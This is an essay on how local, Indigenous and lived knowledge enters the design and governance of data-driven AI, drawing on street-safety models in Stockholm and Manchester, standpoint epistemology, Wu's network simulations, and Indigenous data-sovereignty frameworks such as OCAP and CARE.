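# Local, Indigenous and lived knowledge in the design and governance of data-driven AI

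## What counts as local knowledge, and where AI systems depend on it

Data-driven AI systems learn patterns from collected examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Before a system learns anything, people have to choose what it is for, what to record and what will count as a right answer. Engineers, researchers and officials usually make those choices. There is a long-running dispute about how far they should draw on people with direct knowledge of the matter, such as residents, patients, welfare claimants and Indigenous peoples.

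Kang, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing differences in safety perceptions using GeoAI and survey across neighbourhoods*, built a system to score about a million street-view photographs of Stockholm for how safe each place feels. They showed Stockholm residents random pairs drawn from 4,953 of the photographs. Half the participants picked the place that looked safer and half picked the one that looked less safe, so that the wording would not bias the result. The team trained a neural network on 23,710 of these choices to score any photograph from 1 to 9. They then ran it on the whole collection and averaged the scores within each of the city's 419 small statistical districts.

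They then compared the result with the city's own safety survey, which had asked 20,781 people about their own neighbourhoods: whether they had worried about crime in the past year, whether they felt safe out alone late at night, and how safe they felt in general. The correlation between the two measures was 0.286, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so each measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

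Districts full of bars and shops scored well when people judged them from photographs, because they look prosperous and resemble the inner city. But people who live in heavily commercial districts, or near many transport stations, reported feeling less safe. Residents know what these streets are like when the bars close, which street-view photographs don't show because they are taken by day. The people who judged the photographs were Stockholmers too, so the contrast is between looking at a picture of a street and walking home along it, rather than simply between locals and outsiders.

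This does not show that the residents are right where they disagree with the model. Kang and colleagues point out that older adults tend to overestimate their risk of becoming victims, which may pull the survey scores down where many of them live. A city might also want to know a stranger's first impression of a place. Still, the people who built the model do not think it is enough. Their *What Makes a Place Safe?* (Ceccato, Kang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the Stockholm image scores, warns that such perceptions may not match crime rates, and concludes that choosing what to fix in an area takes good contextual knowledge of it.

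### Kinds of knowledge

The Stockholm residents had local knowledge, which is what people know about a place, practice or institution from living or working in it, often without writing it down. Local knowledge need not be about a geographic area. It also includes a nurse's sense of which forms her hospital ignores.

Lived experience is first-hand knowledge of a condition or situation, such as chronic pain or life under a welfare agency. Someone who has been in pain for ten years keeps that knowledge when she moves to a new city, where most of her local knowledge no longer applies. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) describe lived experience as retrospective, emotional and contextual. They acknowledge the recurring complaint that it lacks scientific rigour, and answer that it complements data-driven methods by showing what they miss. The complaint has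 some merit, depending on the question. A claimant's account of what a benefits interview is like would be hard to improve on, but a count would be more reliable than her estimate, based on one case, of how many claimants the agency turns down.

Indigenous knowledge is knowledge that an Indigenous people holds, tests and passes on under its own rules about who may know and use it. Much of it concerns particular places, so it overlaps heavily with local knowledge, but its rules can restrict who may share it. While a fisherman can tell a researcher where the cod spawn because that knowledge is his own, an elder may have no right to share a comparable fact that belongs to a family or to the people as a whole.

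Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is what people can do or recognise without being able to put it fully into words, such as how to knead dough or pick a face out of a crowd. The term describes the form knowledge takes, regardless of who holds it, so local, Indigenous and lived knowledge can each be tacit or explicit. Much Indigenous knowledge is explicit. For example, the Inuit name Salliq, for an island in the Canadian Arctic, means the island furthest from the mainland, so anyone who learns what the name means also learns where the island is in relation to the others. Explicit knowledge like this can go into a database once somebody asks for it, but tacit knowledge gets into an AI system only if a person who has it labels the examples, or watches the system work and objects.

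### Hayek and Scott

The idea that central offices lose local knowledge is much older than machine learning. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used it to argue against central economic planning. He allowed that a committee of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty or an estate agent's knowledge of temporary opportunities. Hayek argued that an office compiling statistics has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter to a decision on the ground. He concluded that a planner cannot receive such knowledge in statistical form, and must either leave the decision to the "man on the spot" or make it with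 his active cooperation.

Hayek thought the "man on the spot" also needs to know how his work fits into the wider economy, and that he can learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users economise without learning why. This part of the argument transfers badly to AI, because city planners have nothing like a price from which to learn what everyone who uses an underpass knows about it. Hayek's argument about statistics transfers better, though not completely. A dataset of a million photographs keeps far more detail than any table a ministry could have drawn up in 1945. But it omits whatever nobody recorded, and the Stockholm team then lost much of the recorded detail by averaging it within each district.

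In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott focused on a slightly different kind of knowledge, skill. He used the Greek word mētis for the practical intelligence that people acquire by dealing with changing conditions that never quite repeat. Sailing and riding a bicycle both require it, and no novice manages to ride a bicycle on the first try from written instructions.

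His best-known case, which he retold in the online essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted revenue, so their tables recorded timber and firewood but not the fodder, thatch, nuts and medicinal bark that villagers took from the woods. Foresters then replanted the woods to suit the tables, in straight rows of spruce or pine, all the same age. This worked very well for nearly a century, and anyone judging the method by timber yield would have approved it year after year. Then the fertility that the old forest had built up in the soil ran out, and growth and production fell steeply.

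Scott thought that planned systems in general depend on know-how that their official plans leave out. In two East German factories, the most indispensable workers were a mechanic who improvised repairs and a fixer who drove round the country bartering soap powder and wine for spare parts. Neither role appeared on the official chart. Scott disagreed with Hayek about markets, which Scott saw as another formal system that depends on trust and cooperation it cannot create. He also thought that large firms simplify at least as drastically as states do.

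Scott wrote that he was not making a blanket case against planning, and his example of road names shows why. People in Guilford, Connecticut, call their road to Durham the Durham Road. People in Killingworth, Haddam, Madison and Meriden use the same name for their own roads to Durham. The name works for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher can't tell from it which road is meant and needs the state's name for the Guilford road, "Route 77".

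The economist Brad DeLong's reply in Cato Unbound, *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), presses the point with an example from the late Roman countryside. The landlord Flavius Apion's hired men beat tenants who displeased him, and the emperor's inability to see what happened there did not help those tenants. Paul Seabright's *The Aestheticising Vice* objects instead that people enjoy stories in which textbook knowledge fails. It offers one in which textbook knowledge succeeds, about winegrowers who relied on it and produced a vintage that sold at £65 a bottle. Seabright's objection is harder to answer, because a collection of disasters shows that ignoring local knowledge can be ruinous but gives very little indication of how often local knowledge is right.

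### Pluralism, authority and rights

Pluralism of knowledges is the thesis that more than one way of producing knowledge is reliable or legitimate. People often confuse it with relativism, the much stronger thesis that truth itself depends on who is judging. A pluralist can take a 75-year-old Stockholm resident's account of her street seriously and still think that she overestimates her chance of being mugged. For a relativist, whether her estimate is too high would depend on who is judging. An argument against relativism therefore does not refute pluralism.

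Epistemic authority is the standing to have one's judgement on a question accepted as a reason for belief. It differs from the legal or political power to decide. A patient may refuse an operation without knowing any surgery, and a forecaster can correctly predict a flood without having the power to close roads. In AI projects, people can easily have one kind of authority without the other. For example, a developer can treat residents' ratings as the best data available but give the residents no say in whether the system launches.

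There are two separate reasons to involve local people. The epistemic case is that their knowledge improves the system, by making it more accurate or catching errors its builders would miss. Standpoint theory, which holds that people subject to power are well placed to notice how it works, is a strong version of this case. The justice case is that people have a right to be heard about what others record about them and how those records are used, whether or not accuracy improves. A reader can accept one case and reject the other. An engineer might want residents' ratings only until a cheaper sensor does as well, while a tribal council might insist on controlling its data even if an outside model would predict better. If a trial found that participation did not improve accuracy, that would weaken the epistemic case but not the justice case.

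### Where judgement enters a system

A walking-route planner for Manchester and Huddersfield, in northern England, is a good example because its builders are unusually open about their choices. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to caption 654,115 street images from the two places. A second program sorts each caption into low, neutral or high perceived risk, and the planner favours low-risk streets.

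The team first chose to estimate how safe streets feel, because crime records show where people report offences and undercount those most relevant to violence against women and girls. It then used three levels of risk that do not vary by time of day, so the categories cannot describe a street that feels fine at noon and frightening at eleven at night. Anyone who regularly uses such a street could have pointed out the difference. Data collection, which relied on images from Google Street View, added further gaps, and 14.3% of Manchester's walking network ended up with no classification.

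Labels are the examples with answers attached, from which a system learns. Here they were 49 photographs from another country that people had rated for fear of crime. Other projects have asked residents for labels, as *Street Review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025) did with 28 people in Montréal. The objective is the quantity the program maximises or minimises. The route planner minimises distance plus a penalty for risk. The team set the penalties at 0, 1 and 2 for low, neutral and high risk, which treats the two steps as equal. They later doubted this assumption, although other spacings left the overall pattern of results much the same.

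At deployment, a method developed on eight Huddersfield wards was applied to 28 Manchester wards without retraining. Nobody has yet checked the scores against the perceptions of people in Manchester. Builders most easily forget the revision stage. If enough pedestrians follow the planner, the streets it avoids will get emptier, and Parkinson and colleagues note that empty streets feel less safe. Scott describes a precedent in France's tax on doors and windows. Officials counted openings as a stand-in for house size, peasants responded by building houses with fewer of them, and rural health suffered for generations. Residents of the avoided streets are best placed to spot such an effect early. The planner does at least store its captions in plain English, so a resident can read why a street scored badly and dispute the score.

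Early design choices limit what anyone can fix later. A resident who joins at the testing stage can report that a score is wrong, but she cannot add night-time to a system that was not designed to represent it.

### Ground truth, held-out testing and construct validity

Much of the argument over local knowledge is about what tests can establish. Tests compare a model's output with ground truth, meaning the labels or measurements that builders treat as correct. When Parkinson and colleagues asked volunteers in a Huddersfield field study to rate 494 of the images from 1 to 5, two people rating the same image differed by 1.17 points on average. The "truth" for each image was the mean of a handful of such ratings, and a different handful would have given a different mean. This limits how well any model can score. Reliability is the share of the variation in those means that reflects real differences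 between images rather than the luck of who rated them. Even a perfect model cannot correlate with the means above the square root of the reliability. Here the reliability was about 0.525, so the maximum correlation is about 0.72 (Parkinson and colleagues give 0.737). The planner's scores reached 0.262, so disagreement among the raters explains some of the weak result but leaves most of it unexplained.

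Held-out testing means setting some labelled examples aside, training on the rest, and then checking the model's answers on the ones it has never met. It is a good defence against a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out examples usually come from the same batch as the training ones, so a good score cannot reveal that the whole batch is unlike the streets outside. Parkinson and colleagues ran into exactly this. They found a version of their system that scored 44% better on the labelled benchmark images. They had kept the Huddersfield ratings locked away until every design choice was final, and on those the better version reached 0.250, no improvement at all on the original's 0.262. It took local people's judgements to expose the problem, and it also took the discipline of a test fixed in advance. (The raters were volunteers from the project's website, so they do not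 stand for all of Huddersfield's pedestrians.)

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly, as height can. Reasoning ability and safety are both constructs. The classic check is whether different measures of the same construct agree with one another, and agree less with measures of other things. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, notes that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

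Stockholm's result of 0.286 is poor if the photographs and the survey were both supposed to measure "safety". Kang and colleagues think the photographs capture a passing reaction to a scene, while the survey captures a settled feeling that comes from living somewhere. The better measure for a city depends on how it plans to use the number. The photographs might be better for guiding tourists, and the residents' survey is probably better for deciding where to put new street lights. A benchmark score can't settle that choice, and people who agree on all the figures still disagree about who should make it and on what grounds.

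The priority view is that builders should pool perspectives and prioritize those of the people most affected. The self-determination view is that a community's knowledge has its own standards and should stay under the community's control. The common-standard view is that knowledge from any source is welcome, but it must all pass the same tests to be accepted.

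## The case for giving priority to the people most affected

The best-known statement of the priority view is in *Data Feminism* (2020), a book by the American scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. The fifth of its seven principles for working with data is to "embrace pluralism". D'Ignazio and Klein summarise this principle in *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* as the view that "the most complete knowledge comes from synthesizing multiple perspectives", with priority for "local, Indigenous, and experiential ways of knowing".

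D'Ignazio and Klein worry that analysts who work several steps away from the place their data describe, whom they call "strangers in the dataset", can misread the data without noticing, especially if everyone around them treats data scientists as wizards. D'Ignazio and Klein want a range of people to contribute at every stage, from collecting data to deciding what to do about it, and they want experts to pass their skills on to communities. They admit that this is slow. Their evidence that it can still work on a large scale is the EJ Atlas, a worldwide archive of environmental conflicts that researchers assembled with partner organisations and activists, and which held almost 3,000 cases when their book came out. D'Ignazio and Klein also expect this process to produce higher-quality data, but the atlas alone is not enough to confirm this, because nobody built a faster version without local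 partners for comparison.

In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) apply to AI the principle that builders should combine perspectives and give most attention to the people a system affects. Their example is a classifier that helps activists find news reports of feminicide.

The principle's wording has shifted. Its short form gives priority to certain kinds of knowledge, the end of the book's chapter gives it to "those most marginalized", and the version for AI gives it to the people affected. These categories overlap a good deal, but a landlord can have plenty of local knowledge about a street without being marginalised. Someone badly affected by a fraud score, such as a claimant who loses her benefits, may know nothing about how it works.

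### Pooling and priority

The principle combines the claim that several perspectives together give a more accurate picture than any one of them with the claim that some perspectives deserve more weight than others. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, separates the same two ideas in feminist arguments about who should do science. A diverse group might learn more because of its diversity, or because some members' social positions give them better insight.

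The claim about priority needs its own argument, as a simple example shows. Suppose two groups estimate how many people avoid an underpass after dark. Both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, but the second group is less reliable. The variance of the first group's errors (their average squared size) is 1, and the second group's is 4. A plain average of the two estimates has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first group's estimate alone. Giving the first group's estimate a weight of 80% and the second's 20% lowers the variance to 0.8, better than either group alone. But if a builder gives the 80% to the wrong group, the variance rises to 2.6. Priority helps when it goes to the people who are more accurate on the particular question, and a builder can't identify them by appealing to the value of many voices.

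When people disagree about what to call something, there is no number to average, so even a group committed to many perspectives eventually has to choose a label. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Jungs de Almeida, Cruxên and D'Ignazio (2026) studied workshops in which participants labelled data together. They concluded that taking context and pluralism seriously may require "bounding" the context and working towards a "tactical consensus".

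### Standpoint theory

The argument for priority comes from standpoint theory, a feminist tradition that grew out of Marx's account of what workers can see about capitalism. One of the theory's early targets in AI was Cyc, a project to give machines common sense. From 1984, its builders entered facts about the world one at a time, including that an American driver is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than 5 miles an hour over the limit. They tagged this as knowledge rather than belief because they considered it uncontroversial.

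The philosopher Alison Adam objected in 1998 that what the builders treated as uncontroversial was uncontroversial only to people like them. They were mostly white, middle-class men, and a driver's race, age, gender and type of car might all affect the odds of getting a ticket. Keyes and Creel (2022) retell the case in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* and think machine learning has inherited the problem. Its datasets often come from free sources such as Flickr and Wikipedia, so they reflect the people who contribute to those sites.

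Adam's objection shows that a Black driver may have evidence the builders lacked and would probably have questioned the tag, though it doesn't show that the driver knows the true rate of ticketing.

In her 1988 work on situated knowledges, Donna Haraway argued that every account of the world comes from a particular standpoint, even if it seems to come from nowhere. She preferred the standpoints of subjugated people because they "seem to promise more adequate, sustained, objective, transforming accounts of the world", though she warned against romanticising them.

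Sandra Harding demanded that scientists examine their background assumptions as critically as their evidence, a standard she called strong objectivity. Researchers usually check their evidence carefully but leave these assumptions unexamined because everyone in the laboratory shares them. Harding thought a good way to begin was with the lives of people whom the usual framework leaves out. Researchers would draw questions from those lives but still have to find the answers through research, so strong objectivity requires more checking than ordinary science does.

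The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described one way a person's social position can give them useful knowledge. Black women who worked as domestic servants in white households saw those families up close without belonging to them. Collins called such a person an "outsider within", someone who knows how the family behaves in private and has no stake in its flattering picture of itself.

Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, proposed a more cautious version of the theory in 2003. Wylie denies that belonging to an oppressed group automatically makes anyone know more. As Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade*, some members of oppressed groups sincerely accept the ideology that keeps them down, which is a good reason to agree with Wylie. On Wylie's account, people achieve a standpoint by reflecting critically on how power shapes what they and others believe. A standpoint also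 covers only some subjects. People at the margins may "know different things, or know some things better", depending on what they typically experience and how they understand it. An office cleaner may know better than the architect how people use a building at night, but have no special insight into its wiring.

### Why such knowledge goes unheard

People at the margins may have evidence that builders need but lack. In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two kinds of epistemic injustice, or wrongs done to someone as a knower, that could explain why builders lack it.

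Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than she deserves. The law professor Meera Deo found a typical case in her research on American law schools. One woman had counted more than ten times when she made a suggestion to her colleagues, nobody responded, and then a man repeated it to general approval.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the concepts a person needs to make sense of her experience or explain it to others. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving, so the office turned her down. Soon afterwards, a group of women compared their experiences and came up with the term "sexual harassment". A system trained on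 that office's records would have treated Wood's case as an ordinary resignation. A more sympathetic clerk might not have helped much, because Wood could not yet put the problem into words.

Fricker's account explains how people can ignore true and useful testimony. It can't show that any particular piece of ignored testimony is true, since people also ignore false claims.

### Wu's model of one-sided listening

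Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, used computer simulations to show that a group can end up with more accurate beliefs simply because others ignore it. The paper is also a chapter of Wu's dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023).

The simulated people, or agents, all choose between two options, A and B, which might be two drugs. They know that A works half the time. Suppose B works 60% of the time, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Each agent starts with a random level of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is the better option. In every round, agents whose confidence is above 0.5 try B and the others try A. The agents then share their results and update their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

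An agent with a confidence of 0.7 who sees B succeed once raises her confidence to (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.78. If she sees B fail three times instead, her confidence drops to about 0.41 and she stops trying it. Results from A can't change her mind, because A works half the time whatever the truth about B. Once every agent has stopped trying B, the community is stuck with a false belief.

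Wu then divided the agents into two groups. Marginalised agents learn from everyone's results, while dominant agents learn only from those of their own group. Wu illustrates the asymmetry with Blanche, a detective-novel heroine whom Wylie also discusses. Blanche is a Black maid in a white household. The family doesn't take her seriously as a source of knowledge, but she listens to them all day and solves a series of murders. People without power often have to listen to those who have it. Nothing else distinguishes Wu's two groups, and the marginalised one may even be the larger.

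Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. A simulation can end with everyone right, everyone wrong, or only the marginalised group right. The dominant group can't stay right alone, because if its agents kept trying B, the marginalised agents would see the results and come to favour B too. The marginalised group therefore did better than the dominant group under every setting, and it reached the truth faster.

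So far this is just the benefit of having more data. But the marginalised agents also reached the truth more often than agents in a community where everybody listens to everybody, even though agents in both positions receive results from the same number of people. When everyone shares everything, an unlucky early run of failures for B reaches all the agents, and they drop it together. In the divided community the dominant agents miss some of these failures, so they keep trying B for longer. Marginalised agents who gave up too early can then see B succeed and change their minds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had already found that sparser networks sometimes learn more accurately, though more slowly. Here only the marginalised agents benefit. The divided community as a whole reached the truth less often, and took longer, than the one in which everyone listened.

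The size and kind of the advantage depend on the model's assumptions. It disappears in some very easy problems, where agents learn the answer within about three rounds. If dominant agents discount marginalised agents' results instead of ignoring them, both groups always reach the same belief, and the marginalised group's only advantage is reaching it sooner. In another version, agents are mostly linked to their own group, and a marginalised agent hears from no more people than a dominant one does. The marginalised group is still right more often, but it usually takes longer.

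Wu offers this as one way standpoint theory's claim could come true, and leaves open how often it works that way in practice. The model requires the marginalised group to have access to the dominant group's evidence. In a commentary in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Zollman points out that people shut out of education may not have that access, in which case the model doesn't apply. Lived experience also plays no part in the result, because both groups study the same problem with the same tools and neither has experience the other lacks.

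The most troubling point for the priority view is that the advantage comes from a position in a network, whoever occupies it. Wu notes that industrial scientists who read academic papers but keep their own findings secret are in the same position as the marginalised agents, and gain in the same way. An AI company that collects everyone's data and publishes little of what it learns would gain too. If a marginalised community gives its evidence to researchers who never report back, the researchers gain the advantage instead.

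The model also doesn't justify giving more weight to a marginalised agent's results, because a trial of B is equally informative whoever runs it. Marginalised agents have better beliefs because they have taken more evidence into account. Wu advises the dominant group to start listening to them, which would give both groups the same evidence. This supports paying equal attention to both groups rather than giving the marginalised group priority.

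### Oppression or a better view

Any advantage from lived experience must therefore come from somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about how far it depends on oppression. Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about the system that oppresses them, because they tend to have more relevant experience of it and stronger reasons to understand it. But Dror thinks other people can generally come to know the same things, except when the truth of a claim depends on what an experience feels like. How much a knee hurts is one such fact, so it makes sense for medical researchers to train systems on patients' own reports of pain.

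Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, agrees that the advantage isn't guaranteed but thinks the debate has confused having an epistemic advantage with having a standpoint. In her example, a contractor who is not disabled has to make a city block accessible to disabled people. A wheelchair user probably has more evidence about the block, because she deals with its kerbs every day, and she may have become better at spotting obstacles. Toole calls this an epistemic advantage, which comes from the wheelchair user's position. A standpoint requires understanding how the obstacles come about and whose needs the planners had in mind. People reach it through consciousness-raising, in which they compare experiences and work out what explains them. Toole likens this to an expert's training and thinks the contractor could go through it too.

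This account is more useful to someone building a system, because they can learn from it what to look for. It also shows why "the most affected" is a difficult group to consult. A dropped kerb helps a wheelchair user but removes the edge that a blind neighbour feels for with a cane. Both know the block well, and each could give the contractor sincere advice that would make the street worse for the other. Ranking them by how oppressed they are wouldn't help her decide where to put the kerb. She needs to hear from both and then try a design that might suit both, such as a dropped kerb with textured paving.

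Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, defend the much stronger claim that some knowledge of oppression is irreducibly emotional, so that people in dominant groups can't fully acquire it even in principle. One of their examples is a woman who feels uneasy at a sexist compliment although she has learned to think she should be flattered. Her unease makes her aware that something is wrong before she can say what.

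Dror could accept all of that, since an emotion can be the first sign of a problem that the woman later explains fully to a man who is willing to listen. Walter and Mossner disagree with Dror over whether some of what she knows can't be conveyed by any explanation. If they are right that some of it can't, AI builders can't collect that knowledge in interviews and would need people who have it to make some of the judgements themselves. If Dror is right, builders can learn most of what they need by asking, and those who don't ask have little excuse for not knowing it.

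For most design questions, Dror's view is enough. A contractor needs to know which kerbs stop a wheelchair, and a wheelchair user can tell her. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* reaches a similar practical conclusion, that there are good reasons to seek out evidence from oppressed people, short of deferring to them completely. It adds that social position can still be a proxy for things we can't observe. A builder recruiting a panel usually can't check what each candidate has been through, so it is reasonable to start with people whose position makes the relevant experience likely.

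### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks people who try to put standpoint theory into practice often listen to the wrong person. His paper *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* describes a call with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood the story was about. He writes that if he had, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

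Táíwò argues that people who reach influential meetings have usually been selected several times over, and so tend to differ from the people they are supposed to speak for in just the ways that matter. His own parents entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their education and money helped him into advanced classes and then university. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while by his figures 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. If everyone else defers to the people who reach these meetings, the most advantaged members of a group gain control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls elite capture.

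AI projects also filter who takes part. In Huddersfield, for example, volunteers rated the street images. The people whose judgement would be most useful for a safe-route planner may be those who are too frightened to go out after dark, and a field study of pedestrians is unlikely to reach them.

Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches as much as people assume. "Oppression is not a prep school," he writes, and he thinks it damages people's judgement more often than it improves it, though he offers this as a conviction rather than something he can prove. Toole would answer that a standpoint takes work as well as suffering, and Táíwò cites her on this. They disagree less than it may appear, because Táíwò accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory and allows that deferring to the person in the room is often better than ignoring her. He objects to making deference a general rule.

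D'Ignazio and Klein can answer part of his criticism. They ask for long relationships with communities and for experts to pass on their skills, which goes well beyond letting one representative speak first. But an organisation can adopt their vocabulary much more easily than their methods. When critics complained that facial recognition worked badly for some groups, Keyes and Creel write, companies used the complaint to justify collecting more varied faces, and so brought more people under surveillance. Better representation in the data gave those people no say in whether to build the system.

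Táíwò's alternative is to build new rooms, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe, and later produced a report that met the federal limit for lead only by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents found scientists who had their own laboratories and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and the results discredited the report. The state eventually agreed to a $600 million settlement.

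The Flint case fits the version of the priority view that survives these criticisms. The residents deserved to be heard first because they were drinking the water, and their degree of oppression made little difference to that. But oppression made officials less likely to listen, so it is a good guide to where evidence may be ignored. The residents' word deserved more weight than the department's on how the water looked, smelled and affected their households, but not on how much lead it contained, because nobody can see or smell lead at those levels. They needed a laboratory to measure the lead, and they were right to find one.

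## The case for Indigenous and local control over knowledge

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood samples from members of the Havasupai tribe, whose reservation is in the Grand Canyon. The tribe was worried about its high rate of diabetes. Scientists later used the samples for research on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of where it came from. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

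Under the priority view, the researchers should have asked the Havasupai about the new studies and taken the answer very seriously, but they could still have gone ahead. The self-determination view gives the decision to the tribe, because it holds that a people's knowledge and data about them are not raw material for other people's research or AI models. The people have their own ways of checking what they know and their own rules about who may use it. They may also refuse a request without showing that refusing would make anyone's results more accurate.

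Indigenous people sometimes object to the inclusion of their data, even though it can make a dataset more diverse. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports on a talk by Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist, about health companies that use data from Indigenous communities and then often sell products those communities can't afford. Tsosie wants community members to set the research questions, and samples and data to stay on ancestral land.

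The Māori technologist Amber Craig compares today's data collection to the surveying and mapping that came before the loss of Māori land. According to *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Craig expects companies to take Māori knowledge overseas and sell it back to Māori. The comparison is imperfect, because a family can keep telling its stories after they end up in a chatbot but can't keep farming land it has lost. But if the grandchildren ask the chatbot instead, the family has no say in which version they hear.

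Some Indigenous peoples have specific procedures for checking claims. Among the Gitxsan of northern British Columbia, each house (an extended family group) has a formal history of its origins and territory. Its chief recites this history at feasts in front of guests from other houses, who can object to a false claim. Guests who know the land and hold adjacent territory are demanding reviewers, though they are more likely to catch a chief who misstates a boundary than an error that every house shares.

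Researchers can also refuse to publish what they know. In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), the Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson explained that she left some of what she knew about her own community, Kahnawà:ke, out of her published work because she judged that including it would harm the community's claim to govern itself. In AI, people can refuse to hand over data, to sell them, or to allow a particular use. They can also object afterwards. According to *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of North American languages, forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. Objecting afterwards is much weaker than refusing at the start, because it depends on finding the copies and on their holders' willingness to comply.

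### OCAP, CARE and Māori data sovereignty

First Nations health researchers in Canada began drawing up the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998, while planning their own health survey. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their medical details. It controls research about its people from the first question to the published result, and has access to information about them no matter who holds it. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles much easier to enforce because the community doesn't need anyone else's permission. McLauchlan traces such standards to the Canadian federal government's long history of using data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities.

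The CARE principles are broader. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 for Indigenous peoples everywhere:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data should be able to show how the work supports self-determination.
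- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, and they should help judge what counts as harm.

CARE is a companion to the FAIR principles, which are that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that FAIR deals with the technical side of reuse and doesn't require data to be open. A well-catalogued archive of healing plants could be fully FAIR even if the healers never agreed to it.

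The principle of authority to control separates CARE from the priority view. A company could promise collective benefit, responsibility and ethics in good faith and still make every decision itself.

Māori data sovereignty applies the same idea in New Zealand. Its supporters regard data as a taonga, or treasure, which Māori have a duty to protect. The Māori data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga, sets out six principles: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Māori algorithmic sovereignty, a framework from 2024, extends these principles to algorithms. Under rules that covered only data, a company could return every recording it had taken and still keep the model it had trained on them.

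Brown and colleagues define Māori data as data about Māori people or culture, or about environments in which Māori have rights or interests. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, so almost any national dataset is partly Māori data, and a veto over all of it would be unworkable. In practice, control is often more modest. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes Te Whata, a platform that gives tribes access to data about their own people. Most of the data comes from government agencies, which still hold the records but now let tribes use them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes used the platform's vaccination figures to decide which neighbourhoods to visit.

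Even this much control requires knowing what data exist. Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand's universities have no internal system for tracking the Māori research data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori can govern those data.

All these frameworks give authority to groups, whose members disagree. An elder may want to restrict a chant that her grandson wants to put online. Leaders may license recordings on terms that poorer members would have rejected, a case of the elite capture that Táíwò warns about. Supporters can reply that countries pass privacy laws without unanimity, and that members have more influence over a tribal council than over a technology company. Decisions can also be made closer to the people they concern. Brown and colleagues want authority to be held at the appropriate level, which may be a tribe (iwi), a subtribe (hapū) or another Māori collective.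 Kukutai describes digital labels that communities attach to biological data to state their conditions for its use, including one for data in which several communities have rights.

I think these replies justify collective control in general, but they do little for the grandson, because he needs a way to appeal and the broad principles don't provide one.

Good intentions are also not enough to follow the principles in an AI project. Azin and colleagues built a system that finds descriptions of Indigenous knowledge in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. They followed CARE and OCAP, and spent almost two years developing the system's nine categories with Inuit partners, starting from a workshop about muskoxen. The documents were already public, and the team ran them through closed-source models. An expert who works closely with Indigenous partners accepted about 95% of the names and terms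 reviewed, but the communities have yet to carry out a fuller validation. Inuit therefore had a real say over the categories, but other people have so far judged most of the results.

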